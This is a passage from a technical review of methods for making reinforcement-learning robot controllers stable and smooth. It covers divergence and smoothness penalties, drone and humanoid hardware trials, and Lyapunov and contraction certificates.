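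The SAC policies also maintained their performance. GIFT lowered the reward slightly on the walker tasks, from 976 to 974 on Walker Walk and from 759 to 735 on Walker Run. It raised the reward on the humanoid tasks, from 937 to 962 for standing, from 920 to 940 for walking and from 282 to 346 for running. Young and Pugeault report an average gain of 9 per cent on the humanoid tasks, but most of it comes from running, where the uncertainty after GIFT was ±94 points.

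The result for PPO is much weaker. Its policies were most competent at standing and walking with the Walker, where the exponent fell by less than a quarter for standing and rose by about a sixth for walking. The rise is well within the spread between training runs, but a small fall might be too. The reward for walking dropped from 961 to 904. Walker Run is the only task where the exponent of a somewhat skilled policy fell substantially, from 0.1068 to 0.0635, while the reward went from about 650 to 635.

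PPO had never learned the humanoid tasks. Its rewards for standing, walking and running were 84, 28 and 12 out of 1,000 before GIFT, and 13, 4 and 8 afterwards. GIFT trained the robot to repeat the best of 128 runs, but even the best run was poor because the robot couldn't walk. The lower exponents on these tasks are therefore not evidence for the method. Young and Pugeault write that GIFT lowers the exponent by about an order of magnitude for both algorithms, but their figures support this only for SAC.

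It isn't clear why SAC and PPO differ so much. Poor performance before GIFT cannot fully explain the difference, because PPO's walking policy was then nearly as good as SAC's, yet GIFT did not make it more stable.

### Why the exponents stopped just above zero

Every exponent stayed positive after GIFT, so all twelve combinations of task and algorithm would count as chaotic by the usual rule. That rule is probably too strict for the SAC policies, because five of their six exponents are below 0.007, a value that steady, non-exponential growth can produce over 1,000 steps. Those five are also below the 0.01 threshold for a smooth return, and the sixth, Walker Run, is slightly above it at 0.0106.

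In any case, GIFT's reward would probably not produce a negative exponent for a walking robot. The target depends on where the robot is in its stride, not on elapsed time, so a robot slightly ahead of another can stay ahead and still earn full reward. This lasting difference gives an exponent of zero, as in any steady gait.

The reward is also nearly flat close to the target, so a robot that always stays within 0.1 of it loses at most about 5 per cent of the reward, however erratically it moves. GIFT therefore limits the size of deviations more directly than their growth rate. Limiting their size is arguably the better aim for safety, as it was for the tiny vibrations of digitally controlled machines.

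Far from the reference, the reward rises very little as the robot gets closer. Moving from a distance of 3 to 2.9 raises it by about 0.001, compared with 0.15 for moving from 0.3 to 0.2. A robot that starts in an unusual posture may have to make many small improvements before its reward rises much. Young and Pugeault acknowledge that the policy may converge poorly, or not at all, from starting states unlike those in which they recorded the reference. They add that the best run may pass through states that are hard to control, and that GIFT may work less well when the observations leave out part of the state.

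A single reference trajectory covers only a narrow range of good behaviour. At fifty actions a second it lasts 20 seconds, and it may contain nothing useful for a robot that has to turn, carry a load or recover from a push. A library of references from different situations might help, but a tiny difference in posture could then switch the robot from one reference to another. The robot can also switch between parts of a single reference if it passes close to the same posture twice and continues differently each time.

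The evidence does not fully support the word "global" in the method's name. The exponents describe how tiny errors grow or shrink along runs from 100 starting states, but they do not measure the basin of attraction. To measure the basin, researchers would have to push the robot hard in many directions and record how often it recovers.

A comparison group given the same amount of training without GIFT would also make the result easier to interpret. SAC used the same settings in both stages, including 5 million training steps, so the policies with GIFT had about twice as much training as those without it. Extra training on the original reward might explain the small gains in reward, but it seems unlikely to explain a 56-fold fall in the exponent, because the original reward doesn't specifically encourage control of the humanoid's arms.

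### The price of predictability

In the 2026 thesis, which brings the variance penalty and GIFT together, Young writes that the penalty introduces a tuneable trade-off between performance and predictability. The 2024 experiments show only one setting of this trade-off, since the published loss simply adds the penalty to Dreamer V3's own loss. At that setting, the penalty did not consistently reduce the reward, which rose on four tasks and fell on three. The largest drop was about 8 per cent, on Cheetah Run.

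Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, varied the weight of a related penalty. Their training objective is

$$\text{expected return} - k \times \text{entropy rate}$$

where the entropy rate is the average uncertainty about the next state, given the present one, and $k$ sets the importance of predictability. To estimate it, they train a network to predict the next state and use the size of its errors.

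In a deterministic simulator, the true uncertainty about the next state is zero even when the motion is chaotic. The network's predictions are imperfect, however, so the penalty steers the robot towards motion that is easy to learn rather than targeting chaos itself. With $k$ at 0.5, a simulated Walker and the four-legged Ant stayed within a far smaller range of heights and angles than they did under ordinary PPO.

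Two simulated driving tasks show how such a penalty can affect safety. On a busy highway, a car trained with PPO drove at an average speed of 5.6 and lasted 24 steps per run. With $k$ at 0.5, the car was more cautious as well as more predictable. It slowed to 5.1, stopped overtaking and lasted 30 steps. The task rewarded speed, so the car earned less reward per step, but it earned more in total.

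Under a heavy penalty, the car sped up on the roundabout and crossed it at a nearly constant high speed, because the roundabout was the main source of unpredictability and going faster got the car out sooner. The average reward fell to 18, from more than 22 under ordinary PPO, and the runs became shorter. When a run ends early in this simulator, the cause is normally a collision, so the penalty may well have made the car more dangerous while making it more predictable.

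Some researchers doubt that predictable motion is the right target for training. *Complexity-Regularized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) cites the variance penalty and argues that regularisation should make exploration more stable and less random, without aiming for predictable dynamics. This objection is stronger while a robot is still learning than once it works beside people. GIFT partly avoids the conflict by requiring stability only after the policy has learned its task.

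### When the penalties helped

GIFT was most effective on skilled policies whose reward left much of their behaviour unconstrained. The clearest example is the SAC humanoids, which already had good runs to serve as references. A policy without such runs, like PPO's humanoids, needs better task training first. The Walker policies trained with PPO suggest that GIFT does not always help, even when a policy is skilled and has this freedom.

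The variance penalty is most likely to help when the world model is accurate and trajectories diverge fast enough to show up within 15 steps. Trajectories in Walker Stand diverged that fast, and a stable posture is compatible with its reward. Walker Walk diverged almost as quickly but improved far less, so these conditions do not guarantee a large effect. The penalty and GIFT cannot be compared fairly because Young and Pugeault tested them with different algorithms and estimated the exponents in different ways.

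Both methods evaluate the motion while the policy is reacting to it, which is essential for a robot that has to balance. A penalty on open-loop instability, which ignores the policy's corrections, would discourage standing upright. Shah and colleagues rewarded open-loop instability instead, and their results indicate how large this effect could be. With a reward for forward speed alone, their simulated hopper kept its torso at an average height of 0.33 metres. Adding the instability reward raised the average to 0.73 metres, close to the 0.79 metres of a hopper trained on the full hand-designed reward.

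A stability reward also has to specify clearly where the robot should settle. In *Lyapunov Exponent as Physics-Informed Dense Reward* (2026), an agent trained with a reward based on the Lyapunov exponent learned to balance a simulated inverted pendulum. It kept the pendulum almost still, oscillating by 0.01 degrees either way, but 0.25 degrees from vertical. That offset is harmless in a pendulum, but for a robot arm working beside a person, where the arm settles may matter more than how steadily it stays there.

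## Hardware experiments that penalise abrupt actions

Young and Pugeault tested their divergence penalties only in simulation. Smoothness penalties have a longer record on real robots, mostly because real motors cannot follow commands that simulated motors accept. A simulated motor can often reverse its full torque from one step to the next, whereas a real one takes time to respond, and rapid reversals heat its windings and shake its gears. Engineers adopted these penalties to protect machines and make policies work outside the simulator, not to control chaos.

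### The two terms of CAPS

Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, introduced CAPS, short for Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness. It subtracts two penalties from the ordinary training objective $J$:

$$J_{\text{CAPS}} = J - \lambda_T\,\|\pi(s_t) - \pi(s_{t+1})\| - \lambda_S\,\|\pi(s_t) - \pi(\bar s_t)\|$$

The temporal term, with weight $\lambda_T$, discourages changes in action between consecutive steps, and the spatial term, with weight $\lambda_S$, discourages different actions in similar states. The state $\bar s_t$ is $s_t$ plus random noise of about the size of the expected sensor error.

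Suppose a drone's policy is $a = 50x$, where $x$ is the error in its tilt. If $x$ is constant, the action is constant too, so the temporal term is zero. But a sensor error of 0.01 would change the action by 0.5, and the spatial term penalises this sensitivity. Neither term accounts for how the action affects the robot, so neither measures whether trajectories converge.

Learned policies can be jerky even when the task doesn't require abrupt actions. Mysore and colleagues built a tracking problem with one state variable, in which the best action equals the remaining error. Standard algorithms learned a response closer to an on–off switch, which kept overshooting the goal. With CAPS, the learned response was close to the ideal straight line.

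### The drone flights of 2020

The main test used a small four-rotor drone, which the policy had to turn at the rates a pilot requested. Mysore and colleagues compared CAPS with the best policy from Neuroflight, an earlier learned controller that relied on an elaborate reward to encourage smoothness. They also flew a PID controller, the standard hand-tuned method, which responds to the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. The score in the last column of the table multiplies the strength of each frequency in the motor commands by the frequency itself, so rapid oscillation raises it most.

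| Controller | Tracking error (degrees per second) | Current (amps) | High-frequency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.40 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.30 |
| Temporal term only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 1.10 |
| Spatial term only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.37 |
| Both terms (CAPS) | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.16 |

CAPS drew 79 per cent less current than Neuroflight and almost eliminated high-frequency motor commands, but its tracking error was 79 per cent larger. Mysore and colleagues considered the error acceptable for flight. All ten independently trained CAPS policies could fly, compared with only a handful of Neuroflight policies.

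The penalties may not account for all of the improvement, because the CAPS policies also had a much simpler reward. The PID controller's performance shows that the jerky commands came from the learned controller, not the drone. It tracked the pilot's requests nearly twice as accurately as CAPS did, while drawing 3 amps more.

The heat produced in a motor's windings is proportional to the square of the current, so a 4.7-fold reduction in current could reduce this heating about 22-fold. Mysore and colleagues report that Neuroflight's oscillating commands could overheat the motors or make the drone unflyable. A quadrotor can rarely stay level after losing a motor, so if one overheats and fails, the drone can fall on people below. A walking robot could also fall if a knee motor burns out or shuts down to prevent damage mid-step.

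Later drone builders used similar penalties for the same reason. Yu and Lee (2025), in *Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Frameworks for Quadrotor Low-Level Control*, trained with temporal and spatial smoothness terms and a penalty on large actions to avoid overheating and mechanical failure in real flights. Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues (2025), in *SkyDreamer*, used a CAPS-style penalty on a racing drone because policies trained without one can burn out real motors. Their policy, trained with an algorithm from the same family as Dreamer V3, commands the motors directly. The drone reached 21 metres per second and accelerations of 6 g, which shows that a robot trained with a smoothness penalty can still be fast.

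*Autonomous Aerial Manipulation via Contextual Contrastive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removed smoothness terms one at a time from the training of a quadrotor that carries a suspended load. Without the term for smooth rotation, the real drone visibly jittered from side to side and carried its load unsteadily.

### Smooth actions in an unstable loop

A robot can fail while its actions remain perfectly smooth, as the unstable arm in the imitation example would under a strong penalty. Let the same physics describe a robot's deviation $x$ from balance:

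$$x_{t+1} = 1.2x_t + u_t, \qquad u_t = -kx_t$$

The closed loop is $x_{t+1} = (1.2 - k)x_t$, and it is stable only if the gain $k$ is between 0.2 and 2.2.

The Lipschitz constant of this policy is $k$, so a smoothness penalty pushes $k$ towards zero. If the penalty holds $k$ below 0.2, every deviation grows and failure is certain. At $k = 0.1$, a deviation of 0.001 reaches 1 in 73 steps, yet the action never changes by more than 1 per cent of the deviation from one step to the next. At $k = 2.1$, by contrast, the deviation shrinks by 10 per cent per step but changes sign each time, so the motor reverses at every step.

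A penalty can also stabilise the loop if the gain would otherwise be too high. Reducing $k$ from 2.5 to 2, for example, turns growing oscillations into shrinking ones. In Wang and colleagues' control version of the logistic map, capping the gain at 2.5 would remove the chaos. The effect of a smoothness penalty on the Lyapunov exponent therefore depends on the gain the policy would have had without the penalty.

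Lowering the gain helps more when there is a delay. If the policy acts on a reading that is one step old, the same balancing robot is stable only for gains between 0.2 and 1. A policy with a gain of 1.5 would work in a simulator without delay but fail on the real robot, which has the delay, while a policy with a gain of 0.8 would work in both. This may largely explain why smoothness penalties help policies transfer from simulation.

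In *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Shin, Cha and colleagues (2025) limited the sensitivity of a policy for TOCABI, a 100-kilogram humanoid robot, by rescaling its network weights. The real robot vibrated and failed to walk without this limit, but when the limit was too tight, the policy failed to learn to walk even in simulation.

He and Nakamura (2026), in *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, found a similar lower limit for the Unitree G1, a smaller humanoid. They set the bound on the policy's Lipschitz constant at 2.0 and report that reducing it further "would directly lead to control instability". The value of 2.0 applies only to their robot and choice of units, but the one-line example predicts such a limit for any machine that falls over when left alone.

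### Filtering a finished policy

Engineers often smooth a controller's output with a filter that averages recent commands. Adding a filter to a finished policy can make control worse, although it seems simpler than training a new policy. Mysore and colleagues tried several filters on a policy trained for their tracking problem. Two caused slight overshoot and oscillation, and a third led to a complete loss of control.

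The balancing example shows how this can happen. Suppose that the motor receives $v_t$, which is 90 per cent of the previous command and 10 per cent of the policy's new one:

$$v_t = 0.9v_{t-1} + 0.1u_t, \qquad x_{t+1} = 1.2x_t + v_t$$

The loop now has two state variables, $x_t$ and $v_{t-1}$, and each step multiplies small areas in the plane of these variables by $1.2 \times 0.9 = 1.08$, whatever the gain. A stable loop would shrink these areas, so no gain $k$ can make this one stable. With $k = 1$, the unfiltered loop removes 80 per cent of any deviation at each step, whereas the filtered loop oscillates, with swings that grow by about 4 per cent per step.

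A policy could still balance the robot if it also received the filter's last output and had learned to use it during training. Mysore and colleagues managed this on simple tasks but not on the drone. Other researchers have successfully trained humanoids with filters in place, but adding a filter after training is dangerous because the policy then controls a robot that responds more slowly than the one it learned on.

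### Lipschitz penalties on humanoids

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Smooth Humanoid Locomotion through Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, proposed a penalty on the slope of the policy as an alternative to smoothness rewards and output filters:

$$J(\pi) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\|\nabla_s \log \pi(a|s)\|^2\right]$$

Here $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, since it chooses actions partly at random during training. The gradient $\nabla_s$ measures how fast the log of that probability changes with the state. If the randomness is normally distributed with a fixed standard deviation $\sigma$, the penalty equals the sum of the squared sensitivities of the average action to each input, divided by $\sigma^2$.

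Despite its name, the method does not strictly constrain the Lipschitz constant. The constant depends on the policy's steepest response in any state, but the penalty averages over the states the robot visits in training. A policy can therefore have a low penalty and still react sharply in a rare posture, such as halfway through a fall.

In simulation, the method reduced jitter (the average rate at which the action's acceleration changes) from 42.2 to 3.2, while the reward for following commands fell from 28.9 to 26.0. Smoothness terms in the reward gave a jitter of 5.7, and a filter used throughout training gave 7.9. Making the penalty five times as strong reduced jitter to 0.17, but largely by slowing the robot down. Its joints moved at about a quarter of their former speed, and the reward fell to 16.1.

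Chen and colleagues then ran the policies on four humanoids, including a human-sized Unitree H1 and a robot 85 centimetres tall. Jitter was almost the same on smooth, soft and rough ground, and the robots recovered when pushed. These trials show that the policies transfer, but none tested an unsmoothed policy on the same robots, so the evidence that the penalty was necessary comes from the simulations and from TOCABI. The penalty has since become routine in humanoid training, and *DAMP* (2026) adds it to PPO in the same form.

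A Lipschitz penalty does not necessarily make a robot softer to the touch. In most humanoids the policy sets a target angle for each joint, and a motor controller pulls the joint towards it like a spring. If someone pushes the joint, the policy can soften the spring by moving the target in the direction of the push. For a single joint, He and Nakamura's formula for the resulting stiffness is

$$K_{\text{eq}} = K_p(1 - \alpha J)$$

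where $K_p$ is the motor controller's stiffness, $J$ is the policy's sensitivity to the joint angle and $\alpha$ converts actions into angles. With $\alpha = 0.25$, a sensitivity of 2 halves the stiffness. An ordinary Lipschitz penalty pushes $J$ towards zero, where the joint is exactly as stiff as its motor controller.

He and Nakamura penalised stiffness directly. They tied a 2.5 kilogram weight to the right hand of a real G1 robot with a rope, then dropped the weight. The hand settled in 1.2 seconds, compared with 2.4 for a policy trained without the penalty. When the robot stepped on foam pads, its body rotated about half as much as it did with the comparison policy. These results somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because He and Nakamura had removed one smoothness term from the comparison policy and cut the weight of others to a tenth.

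In their simulations, the penalties also fell short in two ways. In one test, the intended maximum stiffness of the hand was 200 newtons per metre, but the measured value was about 400, so the penalty did not enforce its limit. Both kinds of penalty made the actions smoother during walking, but the jitter of the joint velocities rose slightly, so smoother commands did not guarantee smoother movement of the body.

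### Separate limits for arms and legs

A humanoid needs quick legs to catch itself and steady arms to carry things. Instead of applying a uniform penalty, Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, set separate limits for the lower and upper body. For example, joint acceleration could reach 600 radians per second squared in the lower body but only 20 in the upper body.

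The method, DeCap, discourages the policy from approaching these limits by reducing the future reward it can expect. Once a joint reaches 70 per cent of its limit, the training algorithm assigns a probability that the run ends at that step. For an arm joint at 85 per cent of its limit, the probability is 37.5 per cent. The policy learns to stay away from the limits, but no mechanism prevents it from crossing them when it runs on the robot.

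On a real G1, upper-body actions changed at a rate of 0.10 radians per second under DeCap, compared with 0.25 under a policy trained on smoothness rewards. The legs' actions were about equally smooth under both policies, but the legs used 27 per cent less energy under DeCap. Sensors in the head, torso and wrist also recorded less rotation under DeCap on all five surfaces that Panchal and colleagues tested. The improvement was clearest on carpet and grass, while on slopes the head's average rotation fell only from 0.53 to 0.52 radians per second.

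The trial most relevant to safety added a 1.2 kilogram load to the robot's right hand, a load the policies had never carried in training. DeCap completed all its runs unaided, but with the comparison policy the operator had to step in to prevent the load from destabilising the robot. Panchal and colleagues do not report how often this happened, so the comparison policy's failure rate is unknown.

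### When a robot needs an abrupt action

A smoothness penalty can also remove actions that the robot needs, such as a quick step after a stumble. In *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Cao and colleagues (2024) point out that the temporal term of CAPS penalises a steady change as much as a zigzag. The action sequences 0, 1, 2, 3 and 0, 1, 0, 1, for example, receive the same penalty because both change by 1 at each step. Their alternative penalises the difference between successive changes, which is 0 for the steady sequence and 2 for the zigzag. In a simulated tracking task with sudden jumps, CAPS scored −18.6, while both the alternative and an unpenalised policy scored −14.3.

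Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, blame the spatial term instead, because it discourages different actions in nearby states even where they are essential. They keep only the temporal term and increase its weight gradually during training, so that the policy learns to do the task first and to do it smoothly later. On a simulated two-legged walker trained with SAC, this cut the high-frequency score from 1.27 to 0.42 and raised the average return from 4,189 to 4,714. It also reduced oscillation on a physical robot.

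This seems to conflict with the drone flights, where the temporal term alone left far more high-frequency commands than both terms together. Ahn and colleagues prove that the temporal term has an indirect spatial effect. If two states can lead to the same next state, the term pulls both actions towards the action in that next state, and so towards each other. When the penalty uses squared differences, the expected squared difference between the two actions is at most twice the temporal penalty. A stronger penalty, introduced gradually, may therefore remove more of the high-frequency commands than the weak one did in 2020.

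The proof covers only states that can share a next state. Neighbouring states often can, partly because of random exploration during training. But where the loop separates neighbouring states quickly, their possible next states overlap less, so the indirect effect may be weakest where the robot is least stable.

### Training on a moving bridge

Engineers can disturb the robot during training instead of penalising the policy's response. Policies that cope with the disturbances then earn more of the ordinary reward. The disturbances, like noisy demonstrations in imitation learning, give the training algorithm information about stability that a smoothness penalty does not provide.

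In *Bridge the Gap*, Stasica, Bick and colleagues (2025) applied this to the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. They trained 15 policies in simulation, covering five gaits. A third learned on a rigid bridge and the rest on one that oscillated vertically at various speeds. They then tested the policies on a real 13-metre bridge that naturally oscillates about twice a second. Each tested policy crossed eight times with the bridge at rest and eight times with it moving.

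On the moving bridge, policies trained on a rigid surface produced the highest forces in the feet, and policies trained to keep a constant height above the oscillating surface produced the lowest. Policies trained with oscillation also kept the body steadier. In simulation, a robot using a policy trained on a rigid surface drifted sideways so fast that it would have walked off the moving bridge in less than ten seconds. On a motionless bridge, however, the robot drifted when it used policies trained on a moving one.

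The hardware trials cannot show how often the robot would have fallen, because an operator corrected sideways drift by remote control. Stasica and colleagues also left out the pace gait because they feared the robot would fall and be damaged. They trained each policy only once, so some differences may be due to chance.

The real bridge also became part of the closed loop. The trotting robot took about four steps a second, close to a multiple of the bridge's natural frequency, and added to its oscillation. The simulation had ignored the robot's effect on the bridge because the bridge was so much heavier. Even a smooth, well-trained policy can excite motion in its surroundings that the simulation left out.

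No trial here compares a smoothness penalty with disturbance training on the same robot. Researchers usually combine the two. Chen and colleagues, for example, also varied the simulated physics during training.

### Heat, wear, falls and exponents

The evidence that penalising abrupt actions reduces heat is fairly good, though indirect. Mysore and colleagues measured a drop in current, and Panchal and colleagues estimated a drop in mechanical energy. Mysore and colleagues also say that the motors suffered less heating and wear, but they published no temperatures. None of the trials ran robots until parts failed, so the claim that smooth actions make machines last longer is based on engineering knowledge about vibration.

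Transfer from simulation is better documented. The CAPS drones' tracking error was almost identical in simulation (9.26 degrees per second) and in flight (9.28). Smoothness transferred less well, with a high-frequency score about eight times higher in flight than in simulation for CAPS and twenty times higher with the temporal term alone. Shin and colleagues also found that smoothness in simulation did not always predict how much TOCABI would vibrate, so engineers have to measure vibration on the real machine.

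The evidence is weakest on falls. Panchal and colleagues ran each policy three times on each of five surfaces. Even if a policy completes all 15 runs without falling, its true fall rate could be as high as 18 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. Intervention differed between policies only in the runs with a load, and nobody reported injuries or damage as an outcome.

Mysore, Chen, Shin, Panchal, He, Nakamura and their colleagues did not estimate a Lyapunov exponent. Stasica and colleagues call one policy's motion "more chaotic", but they mean more irregular. It is therefore unknown whether any of these robots was chaotic before or after smoothing. Hardware trials of methods with a stability certificate, such as ContractionPPO, address convergence more directly.

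The dropped-weight test by He and Nakamura comes closest to measuring convergence. If the hand's swing starts at the same size and decays exponentially, halving the settling time means doubling the decay rate. The test applies one large disturbance to one hand while the robot stands still. To measure convergence in a walking robot, engineers could give the body many small, identical nudges at the same point in its stride and record whether the difference from undisturbed strides shrinks or grows.

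## What mathematical stability certificates guarantee

A stability certificate is a mathematical function whose verified properties prove that the closed loop is stable everywhere in a stated region, including at states that no run has reached. A training penalty reduces violations of the stability condition at the states a robot visits during training, but doesn't show what happens at other states. Researchers often train with the certificate's formula as a penalty, then try to prove that no violations remain.

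### A Lyapunov function in one dimension

For a robot that should settle at a point, the usual certificate is a Lyapunov function. It gives each state $x$ a number $V(x)$, which behaves like the energy of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. If the closed loop is $x_{t+1} = g(x_t)$ and the target is $x^*$, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, require

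$$V(x^*) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \ \text{ and } \ V(g(x)) < V(x) \ \text{ for all other } x \text{ in the region}$$

The system $x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + x_t^3$, whose basin of attraction ends at about ±0.707, has the Lyapunov function $V(x) = x^2$. After one step, $V$ equals $x^2(0.5 + x^2)^2$, which is smaller than $x^2$ exactly when $x^2$ is below 0.5. The certificate therefore covers the whole basin, whereas the Lyapunov exponent at zero gave no information about the basin's width.

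The conditions alone do not keep the robot safe, because a stable system can stray far from the target before it returns (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2020, *Neural Lyapunov Control*). The protection comes from the level sets, which are the states where $V$ is below some value. Since $V$ can only fall, a run that starts with $V$ below 0.25 stays between −0.5 and 0.5 for ever. The run is therefore safe if every state in that range is safe.

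A stability certificate can prove that a system will converge to an unsafe state. For the earlier system that converged to the unsafe value 1.5, $(x - 1.5)^2$ is a valid Lyapunov function because it falls to a quarter of its previous value at each step.

Testing many states cannot replace the proof. Suppose an engineer claims that $x^2$ decreases everywhere between −0.71 and 0.71, apart from zero, and checks 500 random states. The claim is false only in two thin strips that make up 0.4 per cent of the range, so there is a 13 per cent chance that all 500 states pass. In a robot with many state variables, the states that fail may make up a far smaller share of the region. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) reports that a simulated quadrotor returned to its target from a million random starting states, and describes the result as strong empirical support, not as a proof.

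### A ruler that changes with the state

A contraction metric certifies that runs converge towards one another. It is a matrix $M(x)$ that defines the length of a small displacement $\delta$ at state $x$ as $\sqrt{\delta^\top M(x)\,\delta}$. The loop contracts if every small displacement shrinks at a rate above some positive minimum throughout the region.

With one state variable, the condition for a step to shorten displacements is

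$$M(g(x))\,g'(x)^2 < M(x)$$

where $g'$ is the slope of $g$. In the example the slope is $0.5 + 3x^2$. With an ordinary ruler, $M = 1$, the condition holds only where the slope is below 1, between about −0.41 and 0.41. Farther out, runs can separate at first even though they end up together. Runs from 0.5 and 0.6 start 0.1 apart, and the gap grows to 0.141 and then 0.155 before it shrinks.

A better ruler removes the problem. With

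$$M(x) = \frac{1}{(0.5 - x^2)^2}$$

distances count for more near the edge of the basin, and the condition simplifies to $(x^2 - 0.5)(x^2 - 1) > 0$, which is true throughout the basin. By this measure, the distance between the same two runs falls from 0.52 to 0.48 and then 0.39. Between −0.6 and 0.6, every step shortens distances by at least 5 per cent. The ruler has to change with the state, and for a robot with many joints a neural network can learn how.

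Contraction rules out chaos for runs that stay in the contracting region, but it also rules out an ordinary free-running gait, where differences in timing persist. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) note in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* that all runs approach a single resting state if the region is suitably shaped and no run leaves it. The method therefore suits a robot that holds a pose or follows a reference tied to a clock.

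### Learning a certificate and searching for counterexamples

Engineers used to derive Lyapunov functions by hand or search only among polynomials. In *Neural Lyapunov Control*, Chang, Roohi and Gao trained a neural network to be the Lyapunov function while also adjusting the controller. Their method alternates between learning and checking, as earlier researchers had done with polynomials. *PolarNet* (2026) describes this alternation as a scheme that several later methods share.

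1. A learner adjusts the network and the controller to reduce the Lyapunov risk, which is the average violation of the conditions over a sample of states.
2. A falsifier searches the whole region, apart from a tiny ball around the target, for any state that violates the conditions.
3. If it finds some, they join the sample and the learner tries again. If none exist, the proof is complete.

For a robot that moves in continuous time, the risk over $N$ sampled states is

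$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\max(0, -V(x_i)) + \max(0, \dot V(x_i))\right] + V(0)^2$$

where $\dot V$ is the rate at which $V$ changes as the robot moves, and the target is at zero. The first step treats this formula as a penalty. Only the second step provides a guarantee. The falsifier was dReal, a program for solving nonlinear constraints, which can raise false alarms but never misses a real violation.

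Chang and colleagues applied the method to an inverted pendulum, a wheeled vehicle on a circular path, a two-link balancing robot and a hovering ducted fan. These have two to six state variables. The certified regions were three to six times larger than those of a standard linear controller. Checking the two-link robot, with four state variables, took over 700 times as long as checking the pendulum, with two. For the two-link robot and the fan, they had to relax the conditions slightly to avoid numerical problems in dReal, so those two proofs are a little weaker than the definition requires.

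### The largest systems verified so far

Newer verifiers divide the region into boxes and calculate a guaranteed bound for each. In the one-dimensional example, the next value for the box from 0.5 to 0.6 is at most 0.516, so $V$ is at least 0.25 before the step and at most 0.266 after it. These bounds do not prove that $V$ falls, but splitting the box at 0.55 gives bounds that prove it for both halves. The proof always fails for boxes that touch the target, because $V$ is zero there before and after the step, so verifiers usually leave out a tiny neighbourhood or allow a small tolerance.

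The number of boxes to check grows exponentially with the number of variables. Ten divisions per variable would give a million boxes for six variables and $10^{18}$ for the Walker's eighteen, which would take about 30,000 years to check at a million boxes a second. Real verifiers are much faster than this because they use sloping bounds, split only the boxes that fail and, as Li and colleagues describe, process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) report checks 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal's.

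The systems used in stability certification are still small. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025) covers systems no larger than a planar quadrotor, a drone that moves only in a vertical plane and has six state variables. The quadrotor's controller has two layers of eight units each. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) uses the same kind of drone for its stability benchmark and replaces the drone's physics with a small neural network trained to approximate it. A proof for this benchmark applies to the approximation, so a claim about the drone needs a separate bound on the approximation error.

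Harapanahalli and colleagues went further with a quadrotor that moves in three dimensions and has ten state variables. They trained a controller and a contraction metric together in under eleven minutes, and proved contraction over a region 20 metres wide in each direction, with tilts of up to 22.5 degrees. Their verifier calculates a range for each entry of a ten-by-ten matrix and must show that every matrix within those ranges satisfies the contraction condition. Checking every combination of extreme entries would take more than $10^{30}$ tests, but a theorem from 1994 reduces this to 1,024.

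A proof of contraction can also depend on how the formula is written. For one set of ranges, Harapanahalli and colleagues calculated bounds on the same quantity from two algebraically equal expressions. One gave −5 to 0, which proves contraction. The other gave −5.75 to 1.5, which does not, because that expression uses the same uncertain number several times and the verifier lets each use vary independently.

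The drone has ten variables, but its position and speed do not affect its acceleration, which makes this case easier. Splitting the region into 100 boxes along the two tilt angles was enough. A legged robot cannot be simplified in this way, because the angle of each joint affects the forces on the others. The Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot with twelve motors, has 36 state variables.

A certificate's strength matters as well as its existence. The quadrotor's certified rate is 0.1 per second, and one displacement can be about seven times as long under its metric as another of the same ordinary length. The guarantee therefore allows two runs to move up to seven times farther apart at first, and ensures that they are closer than they started only after about 20 seconds. A steady push equal to 1 per cent of gravity could hold the drone up to seven units from its path, according to the standard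 formula for disturbances. The simulated drone did much better than this, but a safety engineer can rely only on what the certificate covers.

Proofs that cover only a limited time can handle more variables. *Closing the Loop* (2026) checks whether a quadrotor with twelve variables, controlled by a network with three layers of 64 units, reaches a band of heights within five seconds. This is useful to verify, but it does not establish what happens afterwards. Proving stability for larger systems remains an unsolved problem in the most recent work. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) describes high-dimensional verification as an open challenge for the whole field, and *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) leaves it to future work.

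### ContractionPPO's metric and its loss

Zinage, Harutyunyan and colleagues, in *ContractionPPO*, claim a certificate for a real legged robot, the Go1. They trained its policy with PPO and added a second network that learns a contraction metric. The policy turns sensor readings into target positions for the joints, and a conventional controller drives the joints towards them 200 times a second. The metric network also receives the position and velocity of the robot's centre of mass, which are available in simulation. This network is not used when the policy runs on the real robot.

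If $e$ is the difference between the robot's state and the desired one, the method measures its size as $V = e^\top M(x)\,e$ and adds a contraction loss to PPO's own:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{\dot V + \alpha V}{V} + \epsilon\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the desired rate of convergence and $\epsilon$ is a safety margin. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, a state where $V$ falls at a relative rate of 1.5 per second adds nothing to the loss, but a state where it falls at 0.8 per second adds 0.3. In the terms used for Young and Pugeault's methods, this is a divergence penalty that measures divergence with the learned function $V$.

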